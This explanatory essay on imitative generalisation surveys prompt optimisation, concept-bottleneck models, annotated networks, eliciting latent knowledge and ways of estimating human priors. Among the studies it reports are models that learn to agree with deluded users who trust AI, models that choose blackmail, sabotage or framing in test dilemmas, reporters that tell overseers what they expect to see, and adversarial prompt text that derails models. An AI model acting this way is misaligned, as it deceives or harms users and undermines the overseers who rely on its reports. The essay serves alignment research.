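GEPA's largest gains came on tasks where the missing knowledge was easy to put into words. For example, the final prompt for one step of HotpotQA tells the model to search for the documents it hasn't found yet and not to rephrase the original question. Gradient descent did better on AIME-2025, a test of competition mathematics, which looks more like a skill that people acquire by practice. That would fit Barnes's worry about knowledge that is hard to describe, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. GEPA was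 also slightly ahead on the other mathematics test.

GEPA's results depended heavily on which candidate it revised. It keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one example and picks among them at random, favouring those that lead on more examples. On the first four tasks in the table, this raised the average from 48.8 to 61.3. Always revising the best prompt so far reached only 54.9, because the search got stuck on variations of one idea. A search for *z* could easily get stuck in the same way, refining the snow rule without ever reaching the more accurate guidebook.

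GEPA therefore has a written hypothesis, a set of known cases and a search for hypotheses that help a reader get those cases right. It has no prior, so it would keep an absurd instruction that raised the score.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* shows this happening. Biddulph and colleagues ran GEPA on tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, simulated users described delusions, and the reward rose when the model agreed with them, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. The prompt GEPA produced explicitly told the model to check whether the user usually took advice as given and, if so, to confirm the user's suspicions. Models that learned the same behaviour through reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they were sorting users by trust. After another language model deleted the objectionable instructions from the prompts,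 cheating generally fell and performance on the real goal rose across the experiments.

Including a prior in the search directs it towards the best text that people would accept. Deleting unacceptable lines after the search also applies people's judgment, but it may leave a much worse text if the deleted lines were the most useful ones.

In two of the three tasks in these experiments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, and Biddulph and colleagues think some strategies may be inherently hard to express in words. The gap narrowed when GEPA had access to examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. According to a summary from MATS, the research training programme that hosted the work, the team also developed a way to shorten prompts by removing unhelpful instructions, which make the rest harder to interpret.

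### When the reader is a model

In these searches a language model applies the text, and a text can affect a model in ways a person would not expect from reading it. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) described an extreme case, in which optimised prompts that people cannot understand had much the same effect as ordinary ones. GEPA's prompts are readable, but readable prompts can also have unexpected effects. Agrawal and colleagues ran the GEPA search in reverse, looking for harmless additions that would make a model fail. The resulting text included the statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this addition, GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

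Biddulph and colleagues found a milder version of this after their clean-up. In one task, the question included a fake grading script that pointed to a wrong answer. The cleaned-up prompt still had a line describing the model as a logic engine that works with a grading script, and that line made the model copy the wrong answer more often. A person checking the prompt for absurd claims could easily approve the line.

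Imitative generalisation partly protects against this, because *z* scores well only if it helps people, and trivia about honey is unlikely to change how anyone labels a husky. But the likelihood model that stands in for people during the search may respond to odd wording that no person would notice, at least until fresh human judgments correct it.

Using a model as the reader causes another problem, because the search leaves out whatever the model already knows. The winning prompt in the experiment by Madras and colleagues, "Is this hate speech?", worked because Gemini had learned what hate speech is. If a model had somehow learned to predict reservoir levels, the best *z* might be "predict the level", which would teach an engineer nothing. Biddulph and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their model was already cheating before the search began, so the prompt didn't have to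 mention cheating.

There is some evidence that the texts contain real content that different readers can use. Prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from a different company, by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About three quarters of the benefit therefore transferred between the models. Less might transfer between a language model and a water engineer, because they have far less in common than two language models do.

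### A language model as the prior

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, a method closer to the Bayesian side of the proposal. Its hypothesis is a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this bird have a grey breast?", and a simple statistical formula turns the answers into a prediction. The search removes one question at a time and uses a language model to suggest replacements.

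How much data the language model should see before it makes a suggestion turned out to be a subtle choice. If it sees none, it suggests questions from general knowledge, and most of them are irrelevant. If it sees everything, no data are left to check its suggestions against, and the method would have to accept them all. Feng and colleagues show it a summary of a random half, S, and use the other half, T, as a check. They accept a new question *c*′ in place of the current question *c* with probability

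$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(y_T \mid y_S, c')}{P(y_T \mid y_S, c)}\right\}$$

where the other questions on the list stay the same. (In practice they draw several suggestions at once, which complicates the formula slightly.) A question that makes the labels in T more probable always gets in. One that makes them only 0.3 times as probable gets in 30% of the time, which stops the search from getting stuck. The language model's sense of what is plausible enters through the questions it suggests. The method also keeps the different lists it passes through and combines their predictions, so it produces a rough posterior and not only a single best guess.

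One test used photographs of 200 bird species, split into 37 tasks, each to tell apart species from the same family. Feng and colleagues did not tell the language model that the labels were species. The baseline was ResNet50, a standard image network, with only its last layer retrained by gradient descent. BC-LLM got 68.0% right, ResNet50 got 66.4%, and a version built on features that people had chosen and labelled got 65.8%. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and retraining the whole network might have given a stronger baseline, so the result shows only that readable questions can roughly match a network on small datasets.

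The researchers also showed each model birds of a species missing from its training data, so the models should have been unsure. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers. ResNet50 scored 0.91 and BC-LLM 0.87, again with overlapping intervals. The text-based BC-LLM therefore had no advantage over the ResNet50 network, although it did better than the version with features chosen by people, which scored 0.76. Few other tests in this line of work use new cases that differ in kind from the old ones.

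Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough IID data, BC-LLM settles on the questions that best predict the labels, even if the language model's prior is poor. This is reassuring for ordinary statistics but wrong for imitative generalisation, because a large enough D will make BC-LLM include "is there snow in the picture?" whenever that question is among the best predictors, whatever the prior.

Feng and colleagues' hospital study did include human judgments. The task was to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital, using an existing risk score and the doctors' notes. BC-LLM learned from 1,000 patients and raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 on 500 others. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who came back above a random patient who did not, so guessing would score 0.5.) The interval for the new figure runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain is uncertain.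 Four clinicians then rated each question's clinical relevance from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and those from other methods averaged 2.1 or less. These ratings are close to a human prior, but the clinicians made them after the search, so they had no effect on it.

### People as judges and readers

In each of these studies, something other than a person does at least one of the jobs that imitative generalisation gives to people.

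| Method | Who or what judges plausibility | Who or what applies the text |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative generalisation, as proposed | People, during the search | People |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Nobody | A language model |
| *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* | A language model, after the search | A language model |
| Feng and colleagues | A language model during the search, and clinicians after it in one study | A language model answers the questions and a formula combines the answers |
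| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | A rule that favours short descriptions | A computer runs the program |

Most research on finding hypotheses in data also relies little on people to evaluate them. The system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) draws hypotheses from raw data and tests them with formal statistical methods. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024), a hypothesis scores well if a model can use it to classify new examples. Nine people also rated the hypotheses, but mainly to check whether a language model's ratings agreed with theirs. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes human evaluations as subjective, expensive and hard to reproduce, and gives these as reasons to use them sparingly.

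*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) is the study closest to human use. Classifiers can detect fake reviews using words whose relevance is unclear, such as "Chicago". The researchers had a language model guess the broader pattern behind such words, then checked each guess against the data. Participants who saw only the words made speculative and inconsistent guesses about them. Those who saw the patterns compared them with their own ideas about deception, accepting some and rejecting others. People can evidently apply a prior to text that a machine has found, but they may apply it badly by rejecting a pattern that holds in the data.

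A brief search found no end-to-end test of imitative generalisation with human participants. The amount of labour needed for a small version doesn't look prohibitive. If labellers spent two minutes on each of GEPA's roughly 3,900 attempts, they would need about 130 hours. The harder problem is that labellers remember what they have read. A language model can start each prompt with no memory of the last one, but a labeller who has read thirty guidebooks about huskies can't forget them, so their accuracy with the thirty-first would partly reflect what they learned from the others. An experiment would need a steady supply of new labellers, or a design that corrects for what they have already learned.

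### Text that shapes the model directly

Anthropic has used explanatory text to improve how training carries over to new situations, without asking people to apply the text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. It did so in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always avoided such misconduct lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

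Training on a very different dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on those audits, so it had mainly made the test less informative.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories were not based on the test scenarios. Models trained on constitutional documents also did better on a lighter version of the audits than a model trained without them, and kept this advantage through later reinforcement learning. These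 results come from separate experiments with different baselines, so they are only indirect evidence of how explanatory documents compare with test-like cases. The direct comparison on the audits was between test-like cases and advice.

Kutasov and colleagues favour an explanation based on priors. They think that where safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on its prior about how an AI in such a story behaves. That prior comes from its original training text, which includes science fiction with many badly behaved AIs, and the new documents change it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect more cleanly by training models on documents about different specifications of how an AI should behave, then giving them identical further training. The models could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents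 described. So text can determine how a model generalises where its examples leave this open, which is also the purpose of *z*.

But the two uses of text require different kinds of trust. People wrote Claude's constitution to express values they already held, whereas *z* has to be found by search because it contains knowledge people lack. Also, once a network has been trained on a document, its training determines how it applies the document to a new case, a step that imitative generalisation leaves to human labellers. Kutasov and colleagues found that this step can go wrong in a small way. After the training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model.

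## Using an annotated neural network as the hypothesis

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a blind person trying to label the dog photographs. They would need instructions for going through each picture pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges are, and using the edges to identify features such as ears. A guidebook that compares a husky to a wolf would not help. Even a small photograph, 224 pixels square, contains about 150,000 numbers, which would take 42 hours to read at one per second. But a blind person could label the photographs quickly with a network that processed each photograph and a note explaining that one of the network's readings measures pointed ears and another measures floppy ones.

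Barnes doubted that a text could pass on what AlphaFold has learned, because everybody is in roughly the blind labeller's position with protein folding. In the interview with Filan, she described the core problem as finding a form for *z* that people can understand and that is about as easy to optimise as a large network. Her main alternative to text is a neural network with annotations that describe what its parts do. Some parts can remain black boxes, because people need to know only what a part's output means, not how the network calculates it.

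### Optimising weights and descriptions together

Here *z* consists of the network's weights together with the annotations, and its score is the same total as for a text. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Developers train a network on D in the ordinary way, so that it already has parts that respond to features of dogs.
2. They attach descriptions to these parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears".
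3. People look at the descriptions and at how the parts connect, and judge how plausible the whole combination is.
4. People label known photographs with the help of the network's readings, assuming that the descriptions are correct.
5. A search adjusts the weights and the descriptions together to raise the total.

The remaining steps are the same as for text.

The search adjusts the weights as well as the descriptions because a network trained only for accuracy may not have parts that anyone can describe. Small changes to the weights might give it such parts, or remove its reliance on snow. Barnes expects this joint search to be easier than searching for a text that contains all the information in the weights. The descriptions can be much shorter than such a text, and the ordinary training in the first step gives the search a good starting point.

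### How a false description could survive

Some false descriptions would lower the likelihood. If two parts of the network are labelled "pointed ears" and "floppy ears" but respond to boats and aeroplanes, people who trust the labels will misclassify the dogs. A snow detector labelled "husky detector" is harder to catch, because all the huskies in D are on snow and people who trust the label will classify them correctly.

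Barnes relies on the prior to catch this error. People can see which parts feed into the husky detector. If a part labelled "snow" can switch it on without any contribution from ears, tail or coat, they will find the network implausible.

This works only if the label "snow" is correct. Suppose the search keeps the weights but changes that label to "thick pale fur", which makes the connections look sensible. If people give the network a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 with the true label and 1 in 100 with the false one, the new label raises the total by 9.2 nats. It does not reduce the fit to D if snow and thick pale fur always appear together there. The search would therefore select the false label over the true one. It would also select this network over an equally plausible one that used ears and coat, if the snow detector fitted D slightly better.

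The usual way of naming parts would not prevent this. A person or a model looks at the inputs that activate a part most strongly and notes what they have in common, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. In D, those inputs would be photographs of huskies on snow, which support either label.

People could find the error using photographs from D*, even without breed labels. Anyone shown a husky on grass would see its thick pale fur and notice that the "thick pale fur" reading was close to zero. Developers would have to build such tests into how people judge plausibility, because the error would never show up in D. The tests also require people who can recognise the feature without the network's help, so nobody could run them on a part of AlphaFold that responded to something people could not detect independently.

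Annotated networks also weaken one of the main safeguards in imitative generalisation. When the hypothesis is a text, only people generalise from D to D*, but when it is an annotated network, an ear detector trained on D also has to work on D*. If the detector fails on night photographs in D*, people who rely on it will give wrong labels, and the imitator will learn to reproduce those labels.

### "Just trust this big black box"

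In the extreme case, the network has only one description, "this is the correct breed", attached to its output. Like the guidebook that tells labellers to copy a network, it requires people to trust a network they can't check.

Barnes hopes that a hypothesis that exposes the network's structure would score higher than the black box, but it can do so only if it loses little accuracy. If people find it a million times as plausible as the black box, it gains an advantage of 13.8 nats. If the black box gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of 1,000 photographs, the hypothesis can still score higher by giving the correct label a probability of 0.977. With a million photographs, it would need about 0.98999.

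A text would rarely come that close, but an annotated network can, because it can have the same weights as the black box and so make the same predictions. The two then fit D equally well, and the choice between them depends on the prior. This is probably the best argument for annotated networks.

However, the prior may not favour the annotated version, which claims that the output is correct and adds further claims about ears and coats. Adding claims can never make a hypothesis more likely, so a perfectly consistent judge would rate the black box at least as highly. Real people might reasonably rate the annotated version higher, because they can't work out for themselves why the network should be right, and the descriptions give them reasons to believe it is. But the outcome would then depend on how convincing the descriptions are, and "thick pale fur" was convincing too. Barnes told Filan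 that beating the black box "seems sort of doable, but it's very confusing".

### Why the hypothesis may have to resemble the weights

To go beyond a short text, Christiano first suggested a *z* much larger than any network, such as a library of books, which a second model would supply piece by piece. About a year later, in a comment quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he wrote that he had generally moved away from that view. He now thought that *z** would have to reflect the structure of the "unaligned" network, the one that ordinary training on D would produce.

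Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, reached a similar view in January 2021, writing that "z-is-weights is a likely endpoint". He had expected this to leave no separate hypothesis, only a network that answers questions in a debate. By the end of his notes, he thought the method would still add something, because it would look for inconsistencies between the network's answers in different conversations.

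Irving described Christiano as hoping for a "precise homomorphic image" of the network's structure, meaning a copy that people can examine and that preserves how the parts relate to each other. Irving doubted this was practical. His fallback was to resolve a very large number of questions and admit uncertainty about the rest.

If *z* is an annotated copy of the network, the proposal comes close to microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a network, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the network to make decisions. Barnes sees this as safer because developers never deploy anything that resembles an agent, and they can inspect each concept before they rely on it. OpenAI built an early tool of this kind, called Microscope, which shows images of what the neurons in several vision networks respond to.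 Barnes reports that using it taught the team a lot about how to tell dog breeds apart, though she found it hard to say whether such tools could give people everything a network knows.

Imitative generalisation searches directly for something people can understand, whereas microscope AI trains a network first and interprets it afterwards. Imitative generalisation also tests whether an interpretation is right by checking whether it helps people get the correct answers on D. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the two ideas may nevertheless turn out to be the same, and that researchers might do better to work on interpretability directly.

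The overlap is only partial, though. A sighted labeller could study the annotated network, learn that huskies have pointed ears, and then label photographs without it, as in microscope AI, but a blind labeller would have to run the network on every new photograph.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Another approach is to get the network itself to report what it knows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

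Suppose the water authority trains a model to predict its gauge readings. A landslide then jams the gauge at 80%, while the reservoir drains to 55%. The model may need to represent both the jam and the true level to predict that the gauge will stay at 80% while the river downstream rises. If the engineers ask how full the reservoir is, an honest reporter would answer 55%, while a human simulator would answer 80% because engineers looking at the gauge would believe that. The engineers' training examples come from days when they knew the level, and both reporters give the same answer on those days. Solving ELK would mean finding a training method that reliably produces the honest reporter.

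Barnes told Filan that if people could get a model to tell them everything it knew, they could ask it whether it was deceiving them and could use any knowledge that it might otherwise use for goals of its own. She thought this would be enough for safety but was less sure that it was necessary.

In ELK, unlike in imitative generalisation, the model answers the questions itself, and people need a reason to believe it. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving said that solving ELK was one of two remaining ways to make such schemes safe. With a solution, developers would restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people could interpret.

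### ARC's current research

ARC still wants to explain networks, but its explanations no longer have to be readable. In August 2026, Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he had returned as executive director. ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train it against those predictions. For example, an explanation of why a model's answers are accurate on D might show that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

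*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview on ARC's website, explains what "mechanistic" means here, though it admits that ARC has no exact definition. A mechanistic estimate must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The overview's example is estimating how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find that 530 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 53%. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the proportion should be one half and that checking one number gives no information about the others. It then corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives 50.000003%. The true figure is very close to one half. If the argument is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too, but ARC hopes that a better argument can always correct it.

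ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design, some mechanistic method can estimate average behaviour at least as well as running random networks of that design on sampled inputs. Its best result so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, that uses a network's weights to estimate its average output more efficiently than sampling does. ARC has also launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve these estimates.

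The result holds on average over networks with random weights, which have not learned to detect snow or anything else. For a trained network, the algorithm would need "advice" about the structure that training has created. The overview says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. ARC has also done little work on realistic inputs. It has made progress, but it is still some way from solving the problem that annotated networks were meant to solve.

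The overview also gives a reason to doubt that anyone can safely annotate a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible inspection reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could check the descriptions against them. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

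Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons, is the part of ARC's programme closest to the snow detector. Work on it is mostly on hold, and nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

Christiano thinks it is very likely that good explanations of networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

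### Describing internal states in words

Other researchers have made faster progress by having language models write the descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this for activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads each piece of text. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original numbers from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close.

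They measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Both models first learned from Claude's summaries of the text that the original model had been reading, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge the description contains, because an important fact may account for very little of the variance.

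To test whether the descriptions reflected something the model used, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and adjusting related words, then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although this worked only about half the time.

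The descriptions have also helped people find errors they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which English prompts had foreign-language answers. But the descriptions often contain false details, such as naming a king when the text mentioned only his dynasty.

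This is close to Barnes's idea of testing annotations by what a reader can do with them, but here the reader is a model that has to recover numbers rather than label dogs. A joint search would also keep changing the weights, which might make old descriptions useless. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on one model still worked on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss in the variance explained, which is somewhat reassuring.

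Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran something like a small ELK experiment. After removing documents that gave the answer away, they gave Qwen3-8B about 900 blog posts, 1,000 prose excerpts and 850 essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the period of the prose or the essay writer's native language. The model answered once from the document and once from descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in the document. Across 32 wordings of the questions, it was almost always more accurate with the descriptions, so the descriptions brought out knowledge that the model did not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone, so this knowledge was hidden only in the weaker model.

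More training did not always make the descriptions more useful. Reconstruction kept improving over 500 rounds. The descriptions became more informative about the period of a text and about how the model solved mathematics problems over the first 100 rounds, but later became less so. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a description can score well by repeating the text the model was reading. One version of their autoencoder, which received activations from 12 consecutive positions, copied an average of 11.2 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the document, and no description, scored 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full system. Copying did not noticeably harm the other test results, but, like the black-box hypothesis, it can produce a high score without giving people any insight.

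Bazzani and Mossing also added a language model that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, the closest these experiments come to a human prior. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Using it only for a final 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate with much less loss of detail. People judging the plausibility of *z* could easily push it towards vagueness in the same way, although a vague *z* would also help them less with D.

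The descriptions helped least with questions about what a model would have done in other circumstances. In one test, Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When it got the last question wrong, a judge used the description to estimate whether the mark was responsible. Neither longer training nor better autoencoders improved the judge's accuracy after the first 100 rounds. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods of reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information of this kind. If so, a description of how a network handled a husky on snow may not help people predict what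 it would do with the same dog on grass.

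## Estimating how plausible people find a large hypothesis

In the husky example, labellers gave the dog rule a prior of 1 in 100 and the snow rule 1 in 1,000,000. Few people could produce such numbers reliably, so Barnes suggests asking them only which of two hypotheses is more plausible. Developers then fit a model that gives each hypothesis *z* a score *s*(*z*). The usual assumption is that people choose *z*₁ over *z*₂ with probability

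$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(z_1)-s(z_2))}}$$

If nine labellers in ten choose *z*₁, the two scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, which is enough for the search because adding the same constant to every log prior doesn't change the ranking.

The size of the gaps matters because the search adds the log prior to the log-likelihood. Comparisons measure how consistently people prefer one hypothesis to another, not how much more plausible they find it. The two guidebooks should be 9.2 nats apart in log prior. If labellers chose the dog rule 99 times in 100, the fitted gap would be only 4.6 nats, and the snow rule would overtake at the 85th photograph instead of the 171st. If they chose the dog rule every time, the data would put no upper limit on the gap.

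Developers could set the scale by including events with known odds in the comparisons. A labeller who can't estimate the probability of the snow rule may still be able to say whether it seems more or less likely than a coin landing heads twenty times in a row, which has odds of about one in a million.

### When nobody can read the whole hypothesis

Comparisons help less if *z* is as large as a library or consists of network weights. People would then learn about *z* only by asking a second model questions about it, or by reading a debate in which two AIs quote from it.

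Reading a small part of *z* may be enough for making predictions. A labeller with a photograph of a dog needs only the entries on dogs that look like it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that judging plausibility is much harder, because it concerns the whole of *z*. A labeller who has read 500 sound pages knows little about the other 50,000, and if even one statement in those is certainly false, the probability that everything in *z* is true is zero.

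Barnes has a partial answer, which is that people need only judge whether a change to *z* makes it more or less plausible. If two versions of the library differ in one sentence, nobody has to assess the rest from scratch. Suppose the change replaces sentence *a* with sentence *b* and leaves the remaining text *r* alone. The ratio of the two priors is then

$$\frac{P(b, r)}{P(a, r)} = \frac{P(b\mid r)}{P(a\mid r)}$$

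The formula still includes the rest of the library, because whether "the gauge at the dam reads 20 centimetres too high" is an improvement depends on what the other pages say about that gauge. Small errors in these judgments would also add up over a long search, as the likelihood model's errors do over a large D. Barnes was not sure how serious an obstacle this would be in practice.

### A thousand statements at 99%

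Suppose *z* contains 1,000 statements, each 99% likely to be true. If they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

which is a log prior of about −10. If they are 1,000 wordings of one statement, the probability is 0.99 and the log prior is −0.01. If some of them contradict one another, the probability is zero. The 99% figures are the same in all three cases, so they say almost nothing about the prior of the whole.

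Any hypothesis that makes many independent claims will have a low prior, and its rivals may have lower ones, so a low prior isn't a fault in itself. The danger is in misjudging how the statements depend on each other. The first two cases differ by 10 nats, which is as large as the advantage the snow rule gains from 186 photographs. A judge who confused a thousand separate claims with a thousand paraphrases of one claim could therefore reverse the outcome of the search.

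People give overall verdicts on long texts, such as books. Irving thinks they do this by framing the argument around a few statements whose connections are simple enough to think through. He also points out that somebody could exploit this habit by choosing statements that look independent but aren't, which would make the whole set seem far less likely than it is.

### Statements that shade into one another

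Irving's notes, which Evan Hubinger published in 2022 with comments by himself and Rohin Shah, contain an example that makes it look hopeless to sort the statements into groups. Sorting would otherwise be an obvious remedy, since one could then estimate a probability for each group and multiply the probabilities.

The example starts with the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The second statement says that it is very similar to a wolf, the third replaces "large" with "big", and the fourth says that huskies are closely related to wolves. After many more small steps, the sequence arrives at "Tomatoes are usually red." Suppose each statement has a probability of 0.9. The first four are nearly the same claim, so the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. The probability that the first statement and the tomato statement are both true is about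 0.8, because the two are almost independent. The dependence fades gradually along the sequence, with no point at which one group of related statements ends and the next begins.

Such sequences exist in practice. Many models represent sentences as points in a continuous space, and developers can move from one point to another in small steps, turning each point along the way into a sentence. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which these intermediate sentences were almost always grammatical and nearby ones were often on the same topic. In one sequence, "i can't do it" came right before "i can do it". A *z* containing both statements would have a prior of zero, which is another reason to attach probabilities to the statements, although that would complicate the calculation further.

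Irving concludes that a statement can't be conditionally independent of all the others given a few neighbours, but that doesn't quite follow. In a random walk, each position is correlated with many others, yet anyone who knows the positions just before and after it learns nothing more about it from the rest. Irving's example does rule out the simpler hope that each statement depends on only a few others. It may still be possible to find a few statements that screen off the rest, and Irving himself hoped for something like this. But sentences can vary in many directions at once, and nobody has shown how to choose those few statements.

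### The n-way assumption

More generally, Irving hopes that the prior of *z* can be computed from people's judgments about *n* statements at a time, for some small *n*. He calls this the n-way assumption, but doesn't say how to do the computation. The assumption holds for some mathematical objects, such as Gaussian processes, where the averages and pairwise correlations determine everything else.

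Taken literally, it is false for statements in general. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die, and a slightly stricter version of its example compares these two sets of events:

| Events | Each event alone | Each pair together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the first set, a roll of 1 makes all three events happen. In the second, any two can happen together but no roll produces all three. A judge who saw only single events and pairs couldn't tell the sets apart. In both, each event has probability 1/2 and each pair has probability 1/4, as it would if the events were independent. The judge would therefore probably estimate 1/8 for all three, which is wrong for both sets.

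The water authority's document could easily contain a case like the second. It might say that more water flowed into the reservoir than out of it last year, that evaporation and leakage were negligible, and that the level fell. Any two of these claims could be true together, but not all three.

Showing people more statements at a time doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we toss *n* coins and consider *n* + 1 events, which are that each coin lands heads and that the number of heads is even. In a second version, we replace "even" with "odd". In both versions any *n* of the events look independent, but all *n* + 1 can happen together in only one version. The die example is the case with two coins.

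### Debating the probability of the whole

Shah thought ordinary debate might avoid the difficulty. In his example, one debater says that *z* has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other agrees about the first half but gives the second 10⁻¹¹, which makes 10⁻²⁴ overall. They then split the second half, where they disagree, and repeat the process. For a *z* of a million sentences, twenty splits lead to a single sentence, and the judge never has to assess a probability as small as 10⁻³⁰.

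The calculation requires no assumption about dependence, because each step conditions on the preceding text. The difficulty is now in the last step, where the judge has to say how likely one sentence is given perhaps half a million others. Shah proposed that the debaters argue about that too, quoting whatever parts of *z* are relevant. Irving replied that neither of them knew what such a debate would look like or whether a person could judge it. He took this as some evidence that no such protocol exists, or at least that finding one would take work.

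Irving also describes a way to cheat that he calls lying via normalisation. The probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than 100%, but a debate covers only a few of those possibilities. Suppose a river's flow could fall into any of 1,000 ranges. A debater could claim a probability of 1% for whichever range came up. Each claim would sound modest, but together they would add up to 1,000%. Irving would catch this by sampling claims from the whole set and penalising a model whose total came out too high. Hubinger suggested letting a debater cite what its opponent would have said in a different debate. He conceded that a related scheme, in which a simulated market sets the probabilities, has no way to correct an inconsistency that is spread too widely to show to a person. He thought it might help to give people a transcript with links to further text.

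### Safety margins or short rebuttals

Since the n-way assumption isn't exactly true, Shah expected that a capable enough AI would eventually find a misleading argument that exploits this. He thought developers could respond by blocking such arguments, showing that a slightly wrong prior does no harm, or raising *n* as the AIs become more capable.

Irving preferred a softened version of the first, with the alternative that the method might not work. He compared it to computer arithmetic, which rounds every number. For some calculations, mathematicians have proved a limit on the total rounding error, so nobody, however intelligent, can find an input whose error exceeds it. If somebody could prove a similar limit for the n-way assumption, developers could add a safety margin of that size, which would not have to grow as AIs improved. For instance, they could accept a new *z* only if it beat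 the old one by more than the largest possible error.

Such a proof would have to deal with cases like the second set in the die example, where the true log prior is minus infinity and so no finite margin is large enough. A margin could work only for hypotheses that developers had already cleared of hidden contradictions. Irving later named such margins as the alternative to solving ELK. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that a misleading argument would also be harmless if it always had a much simpler counterargument, and it proposes classifying the patterns of dependence that make the assumption fail.

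### Obfuscated arguments

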